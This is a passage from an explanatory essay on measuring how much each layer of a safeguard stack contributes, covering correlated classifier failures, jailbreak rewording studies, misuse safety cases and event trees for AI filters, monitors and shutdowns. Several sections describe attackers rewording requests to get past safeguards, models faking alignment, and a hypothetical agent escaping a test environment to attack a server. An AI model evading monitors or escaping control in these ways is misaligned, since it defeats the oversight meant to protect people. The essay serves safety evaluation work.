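The tests should also include harmless requests, because a layer that blocked everything would never miss a harmful one. Switching off one of two classifiers without adjusting the other may overstate how much protection the disabled one adds, because a developer with only one classifier might make it stricter and accept more false alarms.

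### Why layers fail together

Some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 25,000 of the 100,000 harmful requests are well disguised, and that each layer misses 40% of these, or 10,000, and none of the rest. Even if the layers fail independently on the disguised requests, 4,000 of them (40% of 40% of 25,000) get past both layers.

Common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together, can produce the same result. Suppose the developer trained both classifiers mainly on English, and both always miss the same 3,571 requests in another language. If each classifier independently misses one in fifteen of the rest, each again misses 10,000 in total, and 4,000 requests get past both.

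Tests of A and B give the same counts under both explanations, but a third layer of the same kind would block 2,400 of the remaining 4,000 requests if the problem is disguise, and only 400 if the third layer has the same trouble with the other language. The developer could find out which explanation is right by testing three layers at once, or by retraining one classifier on the other language and seeing whether the joint misses fall.

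Having separate teams build the layers does not guarantee that the layers will fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on one million more.

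The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The results for particular pairs show the danger of assuming independence most clearly. One program failed on 97 tests. A second program, from the other university, failed on only 0.23% of all tests, but those included 94 of the 97. As a backup for the first program, it would have caught only three failures. But it would have caught all 260 failures of a third program, because those two never failed on the same test. We could not tell from its failure rate alone which program it could usefully back up.

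About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true at a computer's limited precision. So programmers who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes, perhaps because some parts of it were harder than others.

Some supporters of using several programs in this way criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that using several programs may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that the result might not extend to other tasks.

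Researchers have raised the same concern about AI alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system's own behaviour safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to share its developer's goals. Three techniques that train a model with feedback from people or other AI systems are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Two other techniques share only one clear vulnerability, the risk that a model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations. These are debate, in which AI systems argue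 opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts.

The comparison helps in choosing which combinations to test, but it cannot give a conditional failure rate. Dung and Mai reasoned from how the techniques work instead of measuring failures, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Two techniques could share five vulnerabilities and still rarely fail together, if the conditions behind those vulnerabilities are unlikely or each technique usually works despite them.

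### Correlated errors in AI models

Safeguards that use language models as classifiers can share errors if the models do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the wrong options. In another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

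However, this measure does not show how often two safeguards fail together. A classifier can only allow or block a request, so two classifiers that are both wrong about a harmful request always agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which divides the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. For the two classifiers in the example, this gives 5% if they are independent (1,000 out of 19,000) and 25% if they share weaknesses (4,000 out of 16,000).

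The value of adding models also depends on how the developer combines their answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If misses on harmful requests followed the same pattern, a stack that blocked a request whenever any model objected would miss far fewer harmful requests than one that took a majority vote. But it would also block every harmless request that any model mistook for a harmful one.

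Correlated errors can also bias the tests. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model's answers marks wrong answers as right if it makes the same mistake. A developer who uses a language model to decide which requests got harmful answers could therefore miss failures that the grader shares with the safeguards.

The most direct measurement comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a preprint on safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. Yang used 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked to test one layer of 174 text-pattern rules and four language models acting as judges.

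One judge missed 59 of the 560 actions. A second judge also missed 59, including 29 (49%) of those the first judge missed. The rules missed about 75 on their own, but only seven (12%) of those the first judge missed. The rules therefore had the larger last-in effect despite being less accurate, catching 52 of the first judge's misses compared with 30 for the second judge.

Yang converts results like these into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules and one judge together counted as about 1.8 to 2.1. By the same calculation, the constructed pair of classifiers with shared weaknesses counts as 1.4 layers.

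Lowering one layer's miss rate may not lower the miss rate of the whole stack. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the actions that any combination of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, but caught two or three of those that each combination of three judges had missed. These results count an action sent to a human reviewer as missed, which can greatly raise a layer's miss rate. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a reviewer, so its miss rate would be 1.4% if the reviewer stopped them all and 9.8% if there were no reviewer.

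The results favour combining different kinds of safeguard, but they do not show that rules and judges fail independently, because too few actions got past both to rule out a moderate correlation. The rules also had an advantage because their developers had used many of the test actions to improve them. The rules missed 53% of the 87 harmful actions from areas they were not designed for. The test also did not include anyone trying to get around the safeguards.

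### When people change their requests

Someone who wants a harmful answer may reword the request after a safeguard blocks it. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three questions about whether layers fail together:

- Can someone get the same harmful answer past each layer alone, using different wording for each?
- Does the same wording get past both layers?
- How often does someone who is trying to get past the whole stack succeed?

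The formula for joint misses applies only to the second question. Two layers might each miss every kind of harmful request when someone words it to get past that layer, yet catch the wording that gets past the other. The stack could then be much stronger than separate tests of its layers suggest. It could also be weaker, because one layer may change what the next has to check.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model and tested them with 100 harmful requests, which a program reworded to get past each safeguard. The program succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards. One classifier reduced this to 3%, while the best of the other six safeguards reduced it only to 65%. But a different rewording method succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier, so even a layer's first-in effect depends on the method of attack.

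They also tried to predict the full stack's failure rate from separate tests of its layers. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the stack failed more often than predicted. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, while the separate tests had suggested it would refuse 60%.

Failures against different safeguards were strongly correlated, but this was weak evidence that the safeguards shared a flaw. Two runs of the same test with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that. Excluding the effective classifier, adjusting for how hard each harmful answer was to obtain removed 71% of the association between safeguards. The result for judges was less certain. Yang found that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their excess joint failures, depending on how he measured it.

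### Why blocked requests are not lives saved

If one person sends 100 harmful requests and the safeguards block 99, that person may still get the answer. Suppose the 100,000 requests come from 1,000 people who each send 100 differently worded requests and need only one answer. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting past both classifiers, the classifiers block 99% of the requests but stop only 366 of the 1,000 people from getting an answer. If the classifiers share weaknesses that raise this chance to 4%, they stop only 17 people.

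One classifier would stop practically nobody, because someone who gets through 10% of the time almost certainly succeeds within 100 tries. So the classifiers are largely redundant when we count requests, but both are needed to stop people from succeeding. Each has a first-in effect of about zero people and a last-in effect of 366.

Now suppose the developer bans each person after five blocked requests, and nobody can open another account.

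| Safeguards in place | People who get no answer, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Bans alone | 0 |
| One classifier | 0 |
| Both classifiers | 366 |
| One classifier and bans | 590 |
| Both classifiers and bans | 951 |

Bans alone stop nobody, because without a classifier, harmful requests go undetected. But adding bans to both classifiers stops another 585 people. Bans also make the classifiers overlap again. With bans in place, either classifier alone stops 590 people, and adding the other stops only 361 more. If each person could open ten accounts, bans and both classifiers together would stop 605 people instead of 951.

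These figures assume that each new wording has the same chance of getting through. Retrying will help less if the classifiers always recognise some topics, and more if people learn from each refusal.

Even the number of people stopped doesn't measure lives saved, because most people who send a harmful request would never have killed anyone. Some are only curious or want to test the system. Among those with a serious plan, some would have failed even with the answer, and others will look for it elsewhere or use another AI system when a safeguard blocks them. Someone who plans an attack, gets blocked and tries again the next year can also be counted twice, which is another form of repeated saving.

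### What a misuse evaluation measures

The AI Security Institute's five principles form a step-by-step plan for evaluating misuse safeguards. Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could follow it. The developer specifies who might misuse the assistant and how, describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and uses the results to build a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is below a set level.

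Their main test measures time instead of the share of requests blocked, which avoids much of the problem of repeated attempts. Testers try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of a dangerous plan. The developer records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards and how many requests succeed.

Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures them separately. The developer lets testers keep their accounts but tells them when they would have been banned. A second group works out how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time for each ban. Suppose a tester spends 40 hours getting answers and would have been banned six times. If a new account takes ten hours to get, the total is 100 hours, and the last-in effect of bans is 60 hours. This method includes the extra bans that better classifiers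 lead to, but it assumes that getting a new account takes as long the sixth time as the first.

The benefit of responding after detection is harder to measure because it depends on how quickly the developer acts. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when someone discovers a way around all the safeguards. With their illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, because dangerous plans take time to carry out. A developer who restores protection within one month therefore does so before the risk becomes unacceptable. One could find the last-in effect of the response by comparing this simulation with one in which the developer does nothing. The effect would be small if a plan took only a few days, because a response that took a month would come too late.

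The evaluation is designed to show whether the safeguards are good enough together, so it does not separate the effect of refusal training from that of the classifiers. To do that, the developer would have to repeat the main test with each safeguard removed in turn. Each test should use different testers, since people who have already found a way through one version may succeed faster with the next. A system card, the report developers publish with a new model, could support attribution if it gave these results and the number of harmless requests blocked in each test.

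### From requests to expected deaths

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the work of Clymer and colleagues as a response to the difficulty of using test results to make decisions. Their model connects the time people spend getting past safeguards to expected harm. If we measure harm in deaths, it becomes

expected deaths per year = serious attempts per year × average chance of success × deaths per successful attempt.

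The first term links requests to people and their plans. It counts only people who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes nearly everyone whose requests the safeguards block. The second term measures capability. The chance of success rises with the time someone invests, and an AI assistant can make that time more productive. The third term converts successful attempts into deaths.

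Safeguards act on the second term. Suppose someone would need 20 weeks to reach a certain chance of success using an assistant without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 15 weeks, they would need 35 weeks to reach the same chance, and a person who would give up after 25 weeks would never reach it. The model therefore requires estimates of both how long the safeguards delay people and how long people are willing to keep trying.

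In a constructed example, 20 people make a serious attempt each year, and each success would kill 1,000 people.

| Scenario | Average chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | 20 |
| Assistant with no safeguards | 1.0% | 200 |
| Assistant with refusal training only | 0.4% | 80 |
| Assistant with classifiers only | 0.5% | 100 |
| Assistant with both | 0.2% | 40 |

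Together, the safeguards avert an expected 160 deaths per year. The last-in effect is 60 for refusal training and 40 for the classifiers, and their Shapley shares are 90 and 70, respectively.

But Clymer and colleagues compare the protected assistant with no assistant, and on that comparison releasing it with both safeguards adds 20 expected deaths a year. The safety case is about whether those 20 deaths are acceptable. The 160 is how many more deaths a year would be expected if the developer released the assistant without safeguards. A developer who claimed to save 160 lives a year without stating the comparison would imply that releasing the assistant had made people safer.

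Nobody knows the number of serious attempts or the deaths per success with much confidence, so the model relies on expert judgement for both. These uncertainties affect the estimated total much more than they affect the division of credit. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, every estimate of expected deaths would be ten times higher, but refusal training would still get 56% of the credit. The developer could therefore have good evidence about which layer contributes more but very little about how many lives the layers save together.

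That holds only if the safeguards do not change who makes an attempt or what they use. The model has a fixed number of attempts a year, by people who make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose cautious values. Assuming that safeguards deter no one is cautious in a safety case, but a claim about lives saved must also account for where people go when they are blocked. If half of the 20 people would switch to an equally capable assistant without safeguards, there would be 120 expected deaths a year instead of 40, and the safeguards would avert 80 instead of 160. Tests of the developer's own assistant would give the same results whether or not people switched.

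## Crediting safeguards against rare catastrophes

If a catastrophe has never happened, deaths with and without a safeguard both have to be estimated with a model. The difference between the two estimates is the expected number of deaths averted, with each possible death toll weighted by its probability. If a safeguard lowers the annual chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it averts 900 expected deaths a year, although in 99 years out of 100 nobody would have died even without it.

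The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in a risk analysis glossary that analysts calculate a probability purely from past events only when those events are common enough. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for that, so analysts divide an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step and multiply those chances together.

### An event tree with three barriers

An event tree starts with an event that could lead to harm and branches at each barrier, with one branch for the barrier working and one for it failing. The NRC illustrates this with a parachutist, who dies only if the main parachute fails and then the reserve does too.

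In a hypothetical example, an AI system begins a dangerous action once every ten years on average, and the action would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded. A filter misses 20% of these actions, a monitor misses 10% of those that get past the filter, and an emergency shutdown fails for 5% of those that get past both. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, the filter stops 800, the monitor 180 and the shutdown 19, and one succeeds.

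The probability that all the barriers fail together is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. With the barriers in place, the catastrophe happens once every 10,000 years on average, causing 10 expected deaths a year. Without any barriers, there would be 10,000 expected deaths a year.

| Barrier | Failure rate | Joint failure rate without it | Expected deaths per year without it | Expected deaths per year if it failed half as often |
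|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.2 | 0.005 | 50 | 5 |
| Monitor | 0.1 | 0.010 | 100 | 5 |
| Shutdown | 0.05 | 0.020 | 200 | 5 |

Halving any one of the three failure rates halves their product, which averts five expected deaths a year. Removing a barrier raises its failure rate to 1, which multiplies the risk by five for the filter, ten for the monitor and 20 for the shutdown. A developer with money for one improvement should therefore compare the costs of halving each failure rate, while one who wants to drop a barrier should compare the last-in effects, which are 40, 90 and 190 expected deaths a year.

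The Shapley shares reflect little of this difference. They are 2,880 for the filter, 3,405 for the monitor and 3,705 for the shutdown. Most of each share comes from the orders in which that barrier is added first, when even the filter on its own averts 8,000 of the 10,000 expected deaths.

The combined effect, 9,990 expected deaths averted a year, is also a poor measure of the remaining danger. If the barriers together let through 1% of dangerous actions instead of 0.1%, expected deaths would rise tenfold, from 10 to 100 a year, but deaths averted would fall only from 9,990 to 9,900.

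Such figures are hard to check against experience. If dangerous actions begin at random, on average once a decade, there is a 37% chance that a decade passes without one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be unsurprising even if none of the barriers worked.

### Which question each importance measure answers

Reliability engineers have standard measures of how much each part of a system matters. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give formulas for them. If Q is the probability of the accident, three common measures are:

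- Birnbaum's measure is Q if the barrier certainly fails, minus Q if it certainly works. It shows how much the accident probability changes when the barrier's failure rate changes by a given amount. Lowering the failure rate by one percentage point averts 0.5 expected deaths a year for the filter, one for the monitor and two for the shutdown.
- Risk achievement worth is Q if the barrier certainly fails, divided by Q as it is now. It shows how many times higher the risk would be without the barrier, which is 5, 10 or 20 in the example. Analysts sometimes subtract instead of dividing, and the result is then the barrier's last-in effect.
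- The Fussell–Vesely measure is the share of the risk that comes from combinations of failures that include this one. It shows how much of the risk would disappear if the barrier never failed. In the example it is 100% for every barrier, because the catastrophe needs all three to fail.

None of these measures divides credit. The Fussell–Vesely values sum to 300% here, for the same reason that attributable fractions can sum to more than 100%.

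Birnbaum's measure for a barrier depends only on the rest of the system, not on how often that barrier fails. Haugen and Rausand say this may be a weakness, but they also suggest that analysts can start with rough failure rates and then look for better data on the parts with the highest scores. That advice suits systems whose failure rates analysts know to within a few percentage points. For rare catastrophes, the rates may be wrong by a factor of two or ten. A factor-of-two error in any of the three rates changes the total by a factor of two, so the filter's low score would be a bad reason to leave its failure rate unchecked.

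*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), warns of other limits. The thresholds for calling a component important are somewhat arbitrary. Some applications, for example, rated a component highly significant if its risk achievement worth was above 100, while others used different numbers, and nobody knew how these choices affected the risk of an accident. The letter adds that a group of components can be important even when no single member is. In the event tree, removing the filter adds 40 expected deaths a year and removing the monitor adds 90, but removing both adds 490.

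### When barriers are not independent

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if each rate describes the cases that reach that safeguard. The chemical industry has a strict rule about this in layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which analysts use to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. They estimate how often something could start the accident, multiply that frequency by each safeguard's chance of failing when needed, and compare the result with a target. According to HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, a safeguard counts only if it is independent of the other safeguards, of the event that starts the accident, and of any outside conditions in the calculation.

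Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, shows how the rule works for a petrol tank that overflows and explodes, as one did at Buncefield in England in 2005. The figures are illustrative. Five kinds of fault could start the accident, such as a stuck fuel gauge or a ship delivering too much petrol. The tank has a high-level alarm, a separate check by an operator and an automatic cut-off, and each fails one time in ten. But the alarm relies on the fuel gauge, so it stays silent when the gauge sticks and gets no credit for accidents that start that way. It also gets no credit when a valve jams open, presumably because the operator could not close the valve.

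With these figures, the explosion would happen about once every 54 years without the three safeguards and once every 46,000 years with them. Halving the failure rate of the operator's check or the cut-off would halve the risk, but halving the alarm's would reduce it by only 41%. Halving a safeguard's failure rate halves the risk only if the safeguard acts on every route to the accident.

Chambers mainly warns against assessing one fault at a time. To meet the target of one explosion in ten million years, the tank needs a further safeguard. An analyst who considered only the most demanding of the five faults would accept a safeguard that failed 1.7% of the time. When all five are added together, it must fail no more than 0.46% of the time.

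Analysts can also overrate a barrier by leaving out something it needs to work. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give the example of pressure relief valves in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. Several companies found that the relief valve itself failed 0.1% to 2% of the time. However, staff had left a nearby shut-off valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag marking it as sealed open, which made the relief valve useless. The committee that wrote the industry's guidebook therefore decided to assume a 10% failure rate unless a site could show that it did better or installed something more reliable. Bridges and colleagues also count any one team of workers only once per accident, however many of its members could intervene. They say that analysts cannot use LOPA if safeguards are not independent, and need an event tree or a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations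 of failures that lead to an accident) instead.

An event tree can handle dependence if each branch uses the conditional failure rate. Suppose the barriers' overall failure rates stay at 20%, 10% and 5%, but the AI system in the example is capable enough to defeat all three in 1% of cases, and they fail independently in the other 99%. The monitor then misses 14% of the actions that get past the filter, and the shutdown fails for 39% of those that get past both. The joint failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.07%, and expected deaths rise from 10 to 107 a year. Halving the filter's failures in the ordinary cases would then reduce the risk by only 3%.

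If the developer knew only the three overall failure rates, the joint rate could be anything from zero to 5%, so a published estimate should give a range of zero to 500 expected deaths a year.

Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by having testers attack most of the safeguards at once, so the result already includes the effect of any weakness those safeguards share. This works when testers can imitate the people the developer is worried about. It would not work for an AI system far more capable than anything available for testing. In that case, the conditional failure rates would have to come from judgement.

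### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the same calculation to the end of humanity. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

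*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one we can halve the most times with the money available. For a large asteroid strike, *g* is close to 1 and we may be able to do little to lower it, so the money should go to detecting and deflecting asteroids and to securing food supplies.

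When each of three layers has a reasonable chance of stopping the risk, additional spending on the same layer will probably achieve less and less, so a large enough budget should cover all three. Suppose that the first $1 billion spent on a layer halves its failure rate, the second cuts the remaining rate by a quarter, and the third cuts what then remains by an eighth. Spending $3 billion on one layer would leave 33% of the original risk (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875), while spending $1 billion on each would leave 12.5%. With only $1 billion in total, there would be no reason to divide it.

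The three factors are conditional probabilities, so the formula is correct even if the layers share weaknesses. The advice about spending also assumes that improving one layer leaves the other factors unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered such interactions. They give the example of traffic restrictions in a pandemic, which could slow the spread of the disease but also slow research on a treatment.

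Layers can also interact because of which catastrophes each one stops. Suppose that without a new prevention programme there would be 200 catastrophes, of which 20 would become global. The programme stops 100 minor ones, all of which the response would have contained. This halves *c* but doubles *g* from 10% to 20%, so the chance of extinction stays the same. Evaluators should therefore ask whether a prevention programme stops catastrophes that the other layers would miss.

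An intelligent opponent makes this problem worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals, and note that anyone who wants to leave no survivors can anticipate people's plans to survive. An agent able to get past prevention may also be better than average at getting past response and resilience.

### Risks that follow one another

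Unlike several barriers against one danger, protections in successive periods improve the chance of survival by more together than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in each of five periods. The chance of surviving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. Removing the risk in one period raises that chance to 0.410, a gain of 0.082. Removing the risk in every period raises the chance to 1, a gain of 0.672, which is more than five times 0.082.

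| Periods made safe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all five | 0.328 | 0.410 | 0.512 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Gain from the latest period | – | 0.082 | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

As with the Hib and measles vaccines, survival depends on every safeguard, so each period made safe adds more than the one before. The combined effect is 0.672, but the five first-in effects of 0.082 each sum to 0.41, and the five last-in effects of 0.200 each sum to 1.

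In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses this pattern to argue that the higher the existential risk humanity faces, the harder it is to defend the claim that reducing it has astronomical value. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many people who think this risk is high also accept that claim.

His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

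*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future after this century is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Let *r* be the risk per century and *v* the value of one century. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The reduction is therefore worth *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because when the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival more, but survival is worth proportionally less.

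More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of later centuries grows in proportion to their distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the present century's value when the risk is 20%, and 50 times the present century's value when the risk is 0.2%. Even an action that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century's value in the simplest model.

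The most promising reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the same 10% cut is worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century at either later risk. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die before the year ends, even if one day is made safer.

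The argument therefore depends on whether the risk will soon fall sharply. Thorstad considers a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive as they become richer, so they spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who think the risk is high are worried about new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

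These are good reasons to doubt that growing wealth alone will make humanity safe. Risk could still fall for other reasons, and Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period. His result is best understood as requiring anyone who claims astronomical value for a safeguard to explain why the people it saves, and their descendants, will not soon die in a later catastrophe.

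The result also concerns the value of the whole future and does not hold for a count of lives saved in one century. With eight billion people alive, halving the risk of extinction averts 800 million expected deaths if the risk starts at 20%, and 80 million if it starts at 2%. By this count, the same proportional reduction is more valuable when the risk is higher.

### What near misses show

Catastrophes may be too rare to count, but near misses are more common. The NRC grades these events at nuclear plants by how likely they were to lead to substantial damage to the reactor's fuel. An event counts as an accident precursor if that chance was more than one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

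The same idea determines how much credit a barrier should get each time it stops something. When the filter in the event tree stops a dangerous action, the monitor and the shutdown would probably have stopped it anyway.

| Barrier that stops the action | Stops per 1,000 dangerous actions | Chance of catastrophe without that barrier | Expected deaths averted per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 800 | 0.5% | 500 |
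| Monitor | 180 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Shutdown | 19 | 100% | 100,000 |

If one dangerous action occurs every ten years, multiplying the stops by the deaths averted per stop gives the last-in effects of 40, 90 and 190 expected deaths a year. The filter stops 42 times as many actions as the shutdown, but losing it would cause about a fifth as many additional deaths. A developer who reported that the filter had stopped 800 actions, each of which could have killed 100,000 people, would overstate its last-in effect by a factor of 200.

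A near miss gives more evidence about the barriers that failed than about the one that worked. If the shutdown has stopped one dangerous action in its only trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. It would need 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 5%. But counts of near misses can reveal shared weaknesses long before a catastrophe does. If the filter misses 20% of dangerous actions, the monitor misses 10%, and they fail independently, 20 of every 1,000 dangerous actions would reach the shutdown. If 50 do, the monitor is missing 25% of the actions that get past the filter.

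Counts of near misses are useful only if people report them consistently. Bridges and colleagues count every case in which only one or two safeguards stood between a plant and an accident, and every inspection that finds a safeguard broken. They think there should be 20 to 100 reports for each accident that causes a loss, but estimate that there are about two. A plant may have few reports because its staff ignore near misses, and a rise in reports may mean only that staff have started to record them.

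Some near misses end well by luck. In the petrol tank example, Chambers assumes that the weather is calm enough for an explosion only 3% of the time, and that the vapour then ignites 80% of the time. If the tank overflows on a windy day and nothing happens, all the safeguards that should have prevented the overflow have failed, so none of them should be credited with saving the people nearby. Without taking that day's wind into account, the chance of an explosion once petrol began to spill was 2.4%, and a record of the incident should give that figure instead of "no harm".

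The wind belongs in the calculation of expected deaths, but it would have blown just as hard without the safeguards, so it cancels out of the comparison. It would become a safeguard if the company chose to fill its tanks only on windy days. The company could then claim credit for the difference between the risk under that policy and the risk on an ordinary day.

The same test applies to AI systems. Suppose that an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and tries to attack a company's server, and consider some ways in which the attack could fail:

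- If a monitor detects the agent and cuts off its access, the monitor earns credit, reduced by the chance that something else would have stopped the attack.
- If the server happens to be offline for maintenance, no safeguard earns credit, and the test environment and the monitor have both failed.
- If an engineer investigating an unrelated fault notices the agent and shuts it down, the shutdown procedure earns credit for working once someone used it. The monitor earns none, because it missed the attack.
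- If the agent stops of its own accord, its safety training earns credit only if an agent without that training would have continued. The developer could test this by running both versions many times in a simulation of the same situation.
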